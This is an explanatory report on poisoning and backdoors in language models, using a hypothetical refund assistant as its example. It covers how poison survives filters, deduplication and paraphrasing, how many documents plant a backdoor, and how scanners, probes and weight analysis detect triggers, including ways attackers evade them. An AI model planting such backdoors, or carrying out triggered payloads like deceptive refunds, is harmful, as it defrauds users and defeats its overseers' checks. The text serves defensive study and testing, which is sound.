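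Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the request for numbers always occur together, so training can link German to either. Linking it to the request takes a smaller change to the model, and that link does nothing in an ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for numbers. Clean examples contain the request without the trait, which leaves only the name to explain the difference. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the name is

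L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same kind of task. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3 per cent alone and 76 per cent with 100,000 matching clean ones. They chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the closeness to the measured 72 per cent isn't evidence for the model.

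The effect vanished when the researchers removed the names from the data, and the model produced no German when they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to show the effect, regardless of how much clean data there was. When the researchers trained all the weights of a Gemma model instead of an adapter, the behaviour appeared but usually faded later in training. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of large models.

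The accounting company could still meet the conditions exactly. Suppose its contractor returns a suspicious batch of tickets, and the company fine-tunes a spare copy of the model on that batch alone. The copy behaves well, so the company mixes the batch with 100,000 ordinary tickets of the same kind. Those tickets supply the contrast the poison lacked. The company therefore has to test a model trained on the final mixture, even if it has already tested each batch.

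### Refusals lost by accident

None of these effects requires an attacker. Insecure code may come from a careless programmer, and a model may pick up a trait that nobody knew its teacher model had. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein found some decline even after training on secure code, so they counted only the additional decline from insecure code as emergent misalignment.

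Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, attribute part of this loss to formulaic refusals. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. The researchers found that models learn such a reply as quickly as any other fixed sentence, with little connection to what the user asked, so later training can easily overwrite it. They compared fixed refusals with replies that explained why the particular request was harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers immediately after safety training and after further fine-tuning.

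| Model | Type of refusal taught | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Specific to the request | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Specific to the request | 10.5% | 70.1% |

Specific refusals held up better, but the models trained on them still ended up giving harmful answers to most of the requests. The researchers gave base models a modest amount of safety training, so these rates don't predict what would happen to a commercial assistant. The refund assistant has a similar weakness, though, if it refuses every off-topic question with the same sentence. Its support tickets contain few off-topic questions, so each round of fine-tuning could weaken that refusal while giving the model little practice at it. The company could add examples in which the assistant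 says what it can't help with and why.

### What to test again after fine-tuning

Task accuracy shows very little of this. Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected models had learned nearly all of the task before they became misaligned, so their task scores would have looked equally good before and after the change. The refund assistant could likewise get better at explaining invoices while becoming more likely to deceive customers or write a phishing email. The company should run the following tests on the model just before and just after each round of fine-tuning.

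| Test | Change it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Billing questions and off-topic questions | Lost refusals, or refusals of legitimate work |
| Refund limits, bank details and other customers' records | New habits in using tools |
| Requests for harmful help, such as a phishing email | Weaker safety training |
| Questions about what the assistant has just done | Deception |
| Open questions unrelated to billing | Emergent misalignment |
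| All of the above, reworded to resemble the support tickets | Misbehaviour that only the training context triggers |

A single safety score can't replace the separate tests. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight original questions, and 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour, most often deception. On average across their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

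Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the assistant fails 30 of 1,000 tests before fine-tuning and 42 afterwards. If the two runs used different prompts, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. If they used the same prompts, the company could compare the results test by test, and might find 4 failures fixed and 16 new ones. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 16 or more being new failures would be about 0.6 per cent.

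A worse result could come from the content of the tickets or from fine-tuning on any data. Domingues and colleagues separated the two by training a second model on the same prompts with good answers. The company could do the same with a few thousand tickets whose replies senior staff have checked or rewritten. If only the model trained on the original replies gets worse, those replies are the cause, and the company can look for a careless habit or deliberate tampering. If both get worse, it should first try a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. It must then repeat the tests on the version it plans to deploy. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits can appear and fade during fine-tuning, so a clean result for one saved copy doesn't guarantee a clean result for another.

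## Screening training data and tracing its origin

A company can check training data before fine-tuning a model on it. Testing the model afterward reveals bad data only once the company has paid for the training, and it can miss a backdoor altogether. Some checks on the data cost almost nothing, but most of them miss poisoned examples that read like ordinary text.

### Recording sources and fixing copies

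A provenance record lists where each item came from, who supplied it and who has changed it since. For the refund assistant, the company would store with each ticket the customer's account, the staff member who replied and every later edit. The record doesn't stop an attack by itself, but if the company learns that someone at its contractor took a bribe, it can remove every ticket that person edited and retrain the assistant. Without the record, it would have to discard everything the contractor had handled.

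The record also lets the company limit how much one person contributes. Such a cap can work because a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. If the company used at most five tickets from each customer, a fraud ring would need 20 accounts to supply 100 poisoned tickets. The cap wouldn't limit the contractor, whose staff handle all the tickets.

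The next step is to make later tampering detectable. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommend giving each dataset a cryptographic hash and a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. They also recommend having anyone who revises the data sign the revision, and recording every change in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing everything. Hashing 100,000 tickets takes seconds, so most of the work is managing the keys and the ledger.

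Hashes only catch changes made after they are computed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that hashes verify data against its source and don't cover tampering before publication. A web page that was poisoned from the start will pass every hash check. Hashes also work poorly for data that is supposed to change. The company's contractor removes names and fixes formatting, so nearly every ticket it returns would fail a hash check. The company has to compare each returned ticket with its own copy and reject any in which a refund amount or the substance of a reply has changed.

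The finished model needs a hash too. Banerjee, who works on AI policy at the institute IAPS, points out that an attacker with access to the deployment servers could bypass every check on the data by swapping in poisoned weights. Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the deployed weights with a reference hash.

### Removing duplicates

Developers routinely remove repeated documents, which also defeats the laziest attack, a thousand copies of one poisoned page. To find near-copies, software can split two documents into short runs of words, A and B, and calculate the share they have in common:

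J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

An attacker can avoid this by having a language model write each document separately. Hu and colleagues combined 20 technical fields, 500 topics per field and 50 writing styles, enough for 500,000 different documents that all state the same rule.

Planted comments survive the removal of duplicate documents even if they are identical. Graf and colleagues found that this step made no difference to how many pages with planted comments remained. Their comments averaged about 37 words. If two unrelated 800-word pages carry the same 37-word comment, their Jaccard similarity J, measured on runs of five words, is only about 0.02, so the software treats them as different documents. Searching for repeated passages would catch exact copies of a comment, but not reworded ones.

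### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 documents into a corpus of 200 million. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded. To leave only 100, a filter has to catch 90 per cent of the poison. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean documents, it discards

0.01 × 199,999,000 ≈ 2 million

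clean documents to remove 900 poisoned ones.

Losing 1 per cent of its text usually does a developer little harm, unless the false alarms fall mainly on one subject, such as computer security. The bigger problem is that only about one in 2,200 flagged documents is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than 33,000 hours, so the developer would probably delete them unread and never learn that someone had attacked it.

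Even a 90 per cent catch rate isn't quite enough, because if the filter catches each poisoned document independently, more than 100 will remain almost half the time. To leave 100 or fewer in 95 per cent of cases, the filter needs a catch rate of about 91.5 per cent. The attacker can also respond by adding documents.

| Share of poison caught | Left from 1,000 documents | Documents needed for 250 to get through |
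| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 100 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 250,000 |

If a filter cuts the share of poisoned documents it misses to a tenth of its previous level, the attacker must plant ten times as many. This is hard for an attacker who has to place each document on a different website, but much easier for one who can publish generated text in bulk. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. The figure of 100 comes from only one kind of harmless backdoor, so it isn't a safety limit.

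### How filters have performed

Graf and colleagues ran pages with planted comments through the filters behind the Dolma 3 corpus. The first filter applied simple rules on features such as document length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words, and 28.8 per cent of pages passed. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed a check for English, and 47.1 per cent of the English pages passed a quality classifier. Together the filters stopped enough poisoned pages to meet the 90 per cent target. They did so only because they remove most pages with comments, poisoned or not, so an attacker can compensate by posting more comments.

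Filters designed specifically to find poison can do even worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example. The detectors were set to flag 2 per cent of the data, the true share of poison. Most configurations caught none of it, whereas flagging 2 per cent at random would have caught two poisoned examples on average. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers, so detectors searching for unusual text had little to find.

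Content checks have a similar weakness. Training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

OWASP suggests monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning. This may expose a crude attack on a small dataset, but not the 1,000 documents in the example. Even if their loss were ten times the normal level, they would raise the average over the whole corpus by less than 0.005 per cent.

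The accounting company has an advantage over a developer that filters the web, because it knows which actions would hurt it. It can search its tickets for refunds above $100, changed bank details and emails to outside addresses, and have someone read every match. The search would find a backdoor if the tickets show the harmful action, whatever the trigger, and should produce few false alarms. It would miss a ticket that describes a false refund rule in general terms, or examples from which the model infers a rule that no ticket states.

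### Treating comments separately

These filters score whole pages, so a bad comment can enter the corpus if it is on the same page as a good article. Graf and colleagues propose three remedies but did not test them.

A developer could strip comments before processing a page, or filter them separately from the article. Few pages have comments, so little text would be lost. Forums are harder to treat this way because they consist almost entirely of users' posts. Stripping comments also doesn't stop an attacker who owns the website.

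A second option is to give less weight to pages that accept comments without an account. According to Graf and colleagues, these pages make up less than 1 per cent of the crawl. An attacker could still register accounts, but this would slow the attack.

The third approach is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat new comments as riskier. Most new comments are harmless, so this would produce many false positives. It would also miss a malicious comment already present in the first snapshot. Waiting for the next crawl would help most on sites with active moderators, who could delete the spam before then.

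For crawled data, NSA instead proposes trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. Its example is an image with its caption. This test is harder to apply to prose, because most prose appears only once and removing duplicates deletes the repetition the test relies on. One attacker can also use automated commenting to post the same claim on many sites.

### Reading a sample

People may notice things that filters miss, but they can read only a tiny part of a corpus. A random sample of the 200 million documents would need to contain about 600,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000 poisoned ones. Reading that sample at a minute per document would take 10,000 hours.

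Sampling from the filter's rejects is far more efficient. If 900 of the 2 million rejects are poisoned, reading about 6,700 rejects gives the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned document, and takes around 110 hours. A filter that is too inaccurate to prove an attack can therefore still narrow the search.

If 100 of the accounting company's 100,000 tickets are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned tickets needs a sample twice as large for the same chance of catching one. Recognising a poisoned ticket is probably harder than sampling one, since a single oversized refund looks like the work of a generous or careless employee. Reviewers should have the refund policy in front of them and sort suspicious tickets by editor, because ten suspicious refunds edited by the same person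 are much stronger evidence of poisoning than one.

### Rewriting the text

Rewriting every document avoids the need to find the poisoned ones. In the test by Graf and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

| What the poison contained | Share that survived rewriting |
| --- | --- |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
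| A trigger string placed before a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing removes nonsensical text but preserves meaning, so it keeps false claims along with true ones. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues predicted that most filters would miss both planted claims and poison that teaches a model to repeat its prompt. Paraphrasing is not a filter, but of these two kinds of poison, only the planted claims survived it.

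The table provides little information about triggers that have a meaning. For example, a good paraphrase should preserve a file path, which was Hu and colleagues' most effective trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, because a language model has to generate roughly as much text as the developer wants to train on. The model can introduce errors as it rewrites. The accounting company has another reason to avoid rewriting, since paraphrasing a refund policy may change what it means.

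### When the learned behaviour isn't in the data

Searching a corpus for a trigger or payload can work only if at least one of them appears in it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither was in the training data.

They began with the gradient of the secret, which is the direction in which the weights would move if a model trained on it. They then searched for other text whose gradient pointed the same way, by maximising

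cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison).

L is the training loss on each text, and a cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical. Training on the poison therefore changes the model much as training on the secret would have. When the poison made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, the secret response still appeared among the largest model's most likely predictions so often that the odds of a coincidence were below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall.

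No search for the secret could have found this attack. But the poison was a jumble of unrelated words, and Bouaziz and colleagues report that an ordinary quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. The poisoner also had to know the model's design and tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and have a similar model to compute the gradients.

The tiny probability is evidence that the models had learned the secret, but it doesn't measure how often a model would carry out a harmful payload. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and no post-training, and the method was designed to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. The experiment shows that defenders can't rely on searches for known content, but they might still be able to rely on filters for unnatural text. An attacker who could get the same effect from fluent prose would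 evade both, but nobody has published a demonstration of that for this method.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

Tracing starts from the other end, with a bad answer that someone has already seen. The company could retrain the model without each ticket in turn to find out which ones caused the answer, but that would take 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

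influence ≈ g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_example.

One g is the gradient for the bad answer, the other is the gradient for a training example, and H describes how the loss curves around the model's current weights. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so some methods leave it out and measure only how closely the two gradients align.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made this fast enough for a full post-training dataset by using only the last four blocks of the network and compressing the gradients heavily. Processing 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

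They tested the method on two models that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. For each model, they collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

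If the scores for each kind of code follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 90 per cent of the insecure examples would also flag about 39 per cent of the secure ones for Mistral and 82 per cent for Qwen. These scores can help reviewers decide which examples to read first, but they are too imprecise to show that a particular example is to blame.

Bulk removal may still be worthwhile. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of a fine-tuning dataset, about 188,000 examples, whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest largely kept their abilities, and an automated attack on their refusals succeeded up to 22 per cent less often. This worked better than filtering with a language model as judge. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic stories, which no content filter would flag as dangerous. The experiment concerned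 harmless-looking data that weakens safety by accident, so it doesn't show how well the method finds deliberately poisoned data.

Influence scores can also be misleading. A controlled evaluation, *Under the Influence* (2026), found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting the examples.

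The accounting company should therefore treat a high influence score as a reason to investigate a ticket. If the assistant issues a $400 refund, the company can rank its tickets by influence, read the top few hundred, remove the suspicious ones and fine-tune again from the same starting model. If the assistant still overpays on the same message, the removed tickets weren't the whole cause.

To search without a known bad answer, Banerjee describes running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the data contains the trigger, the model will process it and may reveal both the trigger and the payload. This requires a tamper-proof copy of the training set, because an attacker could otherwise delete the poison after training. Reading text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, and generating answers adds to that, so searching a large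 pretraining corpus would take a lot of computation. The search would also miss a secret like the one in *Winter Soldier*, which doesn't appear in the training data.

At modest cost, the company could connect the fine-tuned assistant to a dummy payment service, feed it each customer message from the 100,000 tickets, and list every refund above $100. It should do the same with the model from before fine-tuning to see which overpayments are new.

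### What official guidance asks for

The US-led joint guidance of May 2025 is the most detailed on data. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends anomaly detection, duplicate removal and cleaning the data before every training run. It also acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering at web scale, and calls such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". An organisation that can't carry out the necessary checks should avoid web-crawled data until there is a way to establish trust in it.

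The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance considerably, because a developer that never checked its data could sign truthfully. The guidance also says developers should ideally provide evidence that their filters work, such as test results. This evidence would be more useful for the accounting company to request than the certificate.

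Later evidence undermines the guidance's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Five months after the guidance, Souly and colleagues reported that much more clean data barely weakened a backdoor. The advice may still help against poison without a trigger.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre issued its guidance with agencies from seven other countries in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The Centre advises keeping outside data on isolated systems until the data passes automated tests. It also considers prevention often more effective than detection for data risks, and the filters' poor results support that view.

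OWASP's entry on poisoning covers many of the same measures, including records of data origins, checks on suppliers, and version control, which keeps every past state of a dataset. The entry is from the 2025 list. OWASP has since issued a 2026 list, so a company that cites the entry in a contract should specify the edition.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks and discusses known defences, but doesn't set requirements. It is mainly useful as a common vocabulary. The Australian guidance, for instance, links data poisoning to five of the taxonomy's attack codes, so two organisations can check that they mean the same threat.

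Only the EU AI Act imposes a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or pre-trained components. The article doesn't specify a filter, a catch rate or a test. The duty may be delayed along with the other rules for listed high-risk uses. The refund assistant is not a high-risk system, so the accounting company would have to set its own standard for the data, and could write it into its contract with the firm that cleans the tickets.

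## Inspecting and repairing a trained model

The accounting company can't screen the web text behind its downloaded model, but it has the model's weights and can look for a backdoor in them. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find one, because they reveal a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

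A trigger can be something other than a phrase, such as the current year appearing in a system prompt (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds the name of a connected tool, a set of permissions, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore isn't enough to certify how it will behave inside an agent. If the refund assistant's trigger were the name of its payment tool, a tester who chatted with the model without its tools would never set it off.

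### Questioning the model

The simplest inspection is to ask a model whether it has a hidden trigger, but a denial is weak evidence because ordinary training doesn't specifically teach a model to describe its own backdoor accurately. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason backwards from its bad outputs to the trigger that caused them, until it can state the trigger precisely. Unlike questioning, this requires the defender to be able to train the model and presumably to have some way to recognise a bad output.

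### Microsoft's scanner

A defender who has the model files can also scan the model for signs of poisoning. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft to do this. It runs the suspect model but doesn't train it, and it relies on their finding that poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples better than the clean ones.

The scanner starts by giving the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model generates one and often reproduces a whole training example. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of such outputs on average.

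It then looks for recurring text. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, joins strings that overlap, and takes the results from the largest group. This reduces the search from trillions of phrases to a manageable list.

Next it cuts those strings into short token sequences and puts each sequence x in front of a few generic prompts. It ranks them by

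L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence,

averaged over the prompts, where a low score is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. L_attention is low when the rest of the prompt draws little on x, which happens in poisoned models because they process the trigger almost separately. L_entropy is low when the output becomes predictable, and L_divergence is low when x makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

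Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had learned to repeat one fixed sentence when triggered. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked part of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the list of recurring strings didn't include the trigger. The scanner also detected five of six models with a harder backdoor that made them write insecure code.

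The method partly depends on knowing the payload, although the researchers describe it as needing no such knowledge. The last step looked for repeated answers in one experiment and used a tool that counts security flaws in the other, and the ranking formula used different weights in each. To scan for oversized refunds, the accounting company would have to write its own check, such as comparing refund amounts with and without each candidate. The result for clean models comes only from the check for repeated answers, so it doesn't show how often another check would raise false alarms.

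The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers, and the tests covered only fixed triggers. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends it as part of a broader defence.

### What a clean scan is worth

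Suppose that 1 per cent of the models the company might download are poisoned. The true share is unknown, so this is only an illustration. If the scanner misses 5 of every 41 poisoned models and never flags a clean one, the chance that a model with a clean scan is poisoned is

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12 per cent.

The scan therefore reduces the risk to about an eighth. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 20.6 per cent would pass all 13 one time in twenty, since 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206. One candidate from a clean Llama model came close to the threshold.

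| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a model is poisoned after a clean scan | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 0% | 0.12% | 100% |
| 88% | 1% | 0.12% | 47% |
| 88% | 20% | 0.15% | 4% |
| 44% | 20% | 0.70% | 2% |

False alarms barely affect the value of a clean scan, but they matter a great deal when the scanner flags something. Before accusing a developer, the company should test the reconstructed trigger and see how the model responds.

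The last row assumes that half of all real backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't find, which halves its detection rate. A clean scan then leaves most of the original risk in place. The 88 per cent figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted by one general method, and an attacker could use another. The length triggers in MetaBackdoor, for example, contain no string for the scanner to recover.

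### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that Anthropic researchers built in 2024 for the Sleeper Agents models. It scores an input x by

⟨h(x), u⟩,

where h(x) is the activity at one layer when the model reaches the end of the input, and u is a fixed direction. To find u, a researcher can take questions with a trustworthy and an untrustworthy answer and subtract the average activity for one kind from the average for the other. Neither the trigger nor the payload has to appear in those questions.

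However, the probe can detect a triggered input only when it receives one. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender inspecting a model rarely has prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring live conversations than for ruling out a backdoor before deployment.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt this probe using 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on other backdoors. It scored a triggered prompt higher than a clean one 53 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model, where chance would give 50 per cent. They compared it with a classifier that used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. After training on a single backdoor that disabled refusals,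 the classifier scored 60 to 81 per cent on others and did better than the probe on five of the six models. These rates are too low for an alarm on live traffic, where nearly every prompt is clean and most alarms would be false.

A probe can also miss a signal that affects the model's output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a three-word Latin trigger switches the output from English to French. Probes that reliably recognised ordinary French text classified the triggered text as English through much of the network. But corrupting the activity at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch to French, which shows that the signal was present in a form the probes had not been trained to detect.

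Finding the features related to a backdoor doesn't explain how to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues used a model's internals to look for the situation that triggers a known payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

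### Comparing the model with a reference

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this assumption with a backdoor triggered by meaning. Their model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned data. A scanner that looks for recurring strings would then have little memorised text to search, and the messages that trigger the backdoor may have no string in common.

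Their own method needs a second model that the defender believes to be clean. They fine-tune this reference to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

Σₓ Σ_l ‖h_l,ref(x) − h_l,suspect(x)‖²,

where l runs over the layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for those where their activity still differs.

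The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. For the model with the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out. Neither group met the trigger condition, so a tester reading the answers would have noticed nothing, but together the two groups suggest what the trigger is. The method also ranked relevant groups well above chance for the other seven backdoored models, though it was much weaker at finding political censorship in two Chinese models.

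The accounting company could build its groups from the subjects of its own tickets. If complaints about a particular month or product stand out, it could test those cases with a dummy payment service. However, the method only ranks the groups, and a clean model also has a highest-ranked group, so a high rank doesn't prove there is a backdoor. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts that could reveal it. The reference model also has to be free of the same backdoor, which the company can't assume if both models come from the same developer.

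All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately placed a few prompt groups near the triggers. They also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method and concluded that evasion ruins the backdoor. But in one run the telltale prompt group fell from 1st to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time, which would be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

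### Reading the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk if it can use tools. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examines the model's weights without running it. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the changes to the weights that first process that token should affect it unusually strongly.

For each token k, the method calculates

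σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖ and z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

ΔW is the difference between the weights of the suspect model and a trusted fine-tuned model with the same base, and xₖ is the typical input that token k produces at that layer, measured on the base model. The raw score σ is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the average score μ(k) of clean fine-tuned models from σ and divides by the standard deviation s(k) of their scores. It reports the token with the highest result across the early layers.

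Khilar set the procedure in advance and tried it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Each time, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 belonged to the trigger phrase. The accounting company could use this method to check whether its contractor had tampered with the model. It would need about six clean versions of the model it downloaded, which it could make by fine-tuning that model on unrelated data. The method wouldn't find a backdoor already in the downloaded model, because the subtraction removes everything the versions have in common.

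The evidence doesn't cover models as large as those a company would deploy. None of Khilar's models had more than half a billion parameters, and all of them learned the same artificial task. Another detector Khilar cites, which also examines only weights, separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored only 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Attackers who know how Khilar's method works can also defeat it, in one case without weakening the backdoor.

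### Backdoors that no inspection can find

All these methods look for traces left by an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor without leaving traces that a defender could find in practice. Their results concern classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loans. The backdoor lets the attacker change any decision by slightly altering the input.

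Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The backdoor activates only if the input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A tester who can only query the original and backdoored classifiers cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ, but someone who reads the model's code or weights might still notice the signature check.

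The second construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the weights and training data, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer is random. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing the resulting model from a clean one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. The proof depends on that belief being correct, as do the security proofs for much modern encryption.

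Later work weakens some of these conditions. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result to a large class of deep feedforward networks. Their clean and backdoored models have nearly the same statistical distribution, so an inspector couldn't reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the idea to modern trained networks but acknowledges that the original proofs don't cover them, so undetectability is a conjecture for those networks.

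The proofs assume an attacker who constructs the model, so they don't show that a poisoned web page or support ticket can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would leave detectable traces. Khilar also cites an argument that a trigger too complex for an inspector to reconstruct would be too complex for a model to learn from examples. Even if that is right, it only means that such backdoors can be found in principle, and today's scanners still miss some. For the accounting company, the theory matters most when it downloads a model from a stranger. No scan can prove that such a model is clean, so the company has to rely on knowing who built it.

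### Repairing the model

If the company finds or has good reason to suspect a backdoor, the cheapest response is more training on clean data. As the earlier experiments showed, this can remove most of a backdoor, leave it largely intact or even strengthen it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that their signature-based backdoor can survive such training. Clean training may reduce the risk from an unknown backdoor, but the company can't count on it to remove one.

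Adversarial training normally uses prompts that make a model misbehave, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger won't have those prompts. A variant instead searches for a disturbance of the model's internal activity that produces bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repairs that rely on retraining as expensive and note that they often need tuning for each model.

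Mahmoud and colleagues provide related evidence that acting on internal states can work. They identified a few features shared by several backdoors. Suppressing one of these features reduced a backdoor's success by 96 per cent when the backdoor was planted by fine-tuning, but by only 42 per cent when the same behaviour was planted by editing the weights directly.

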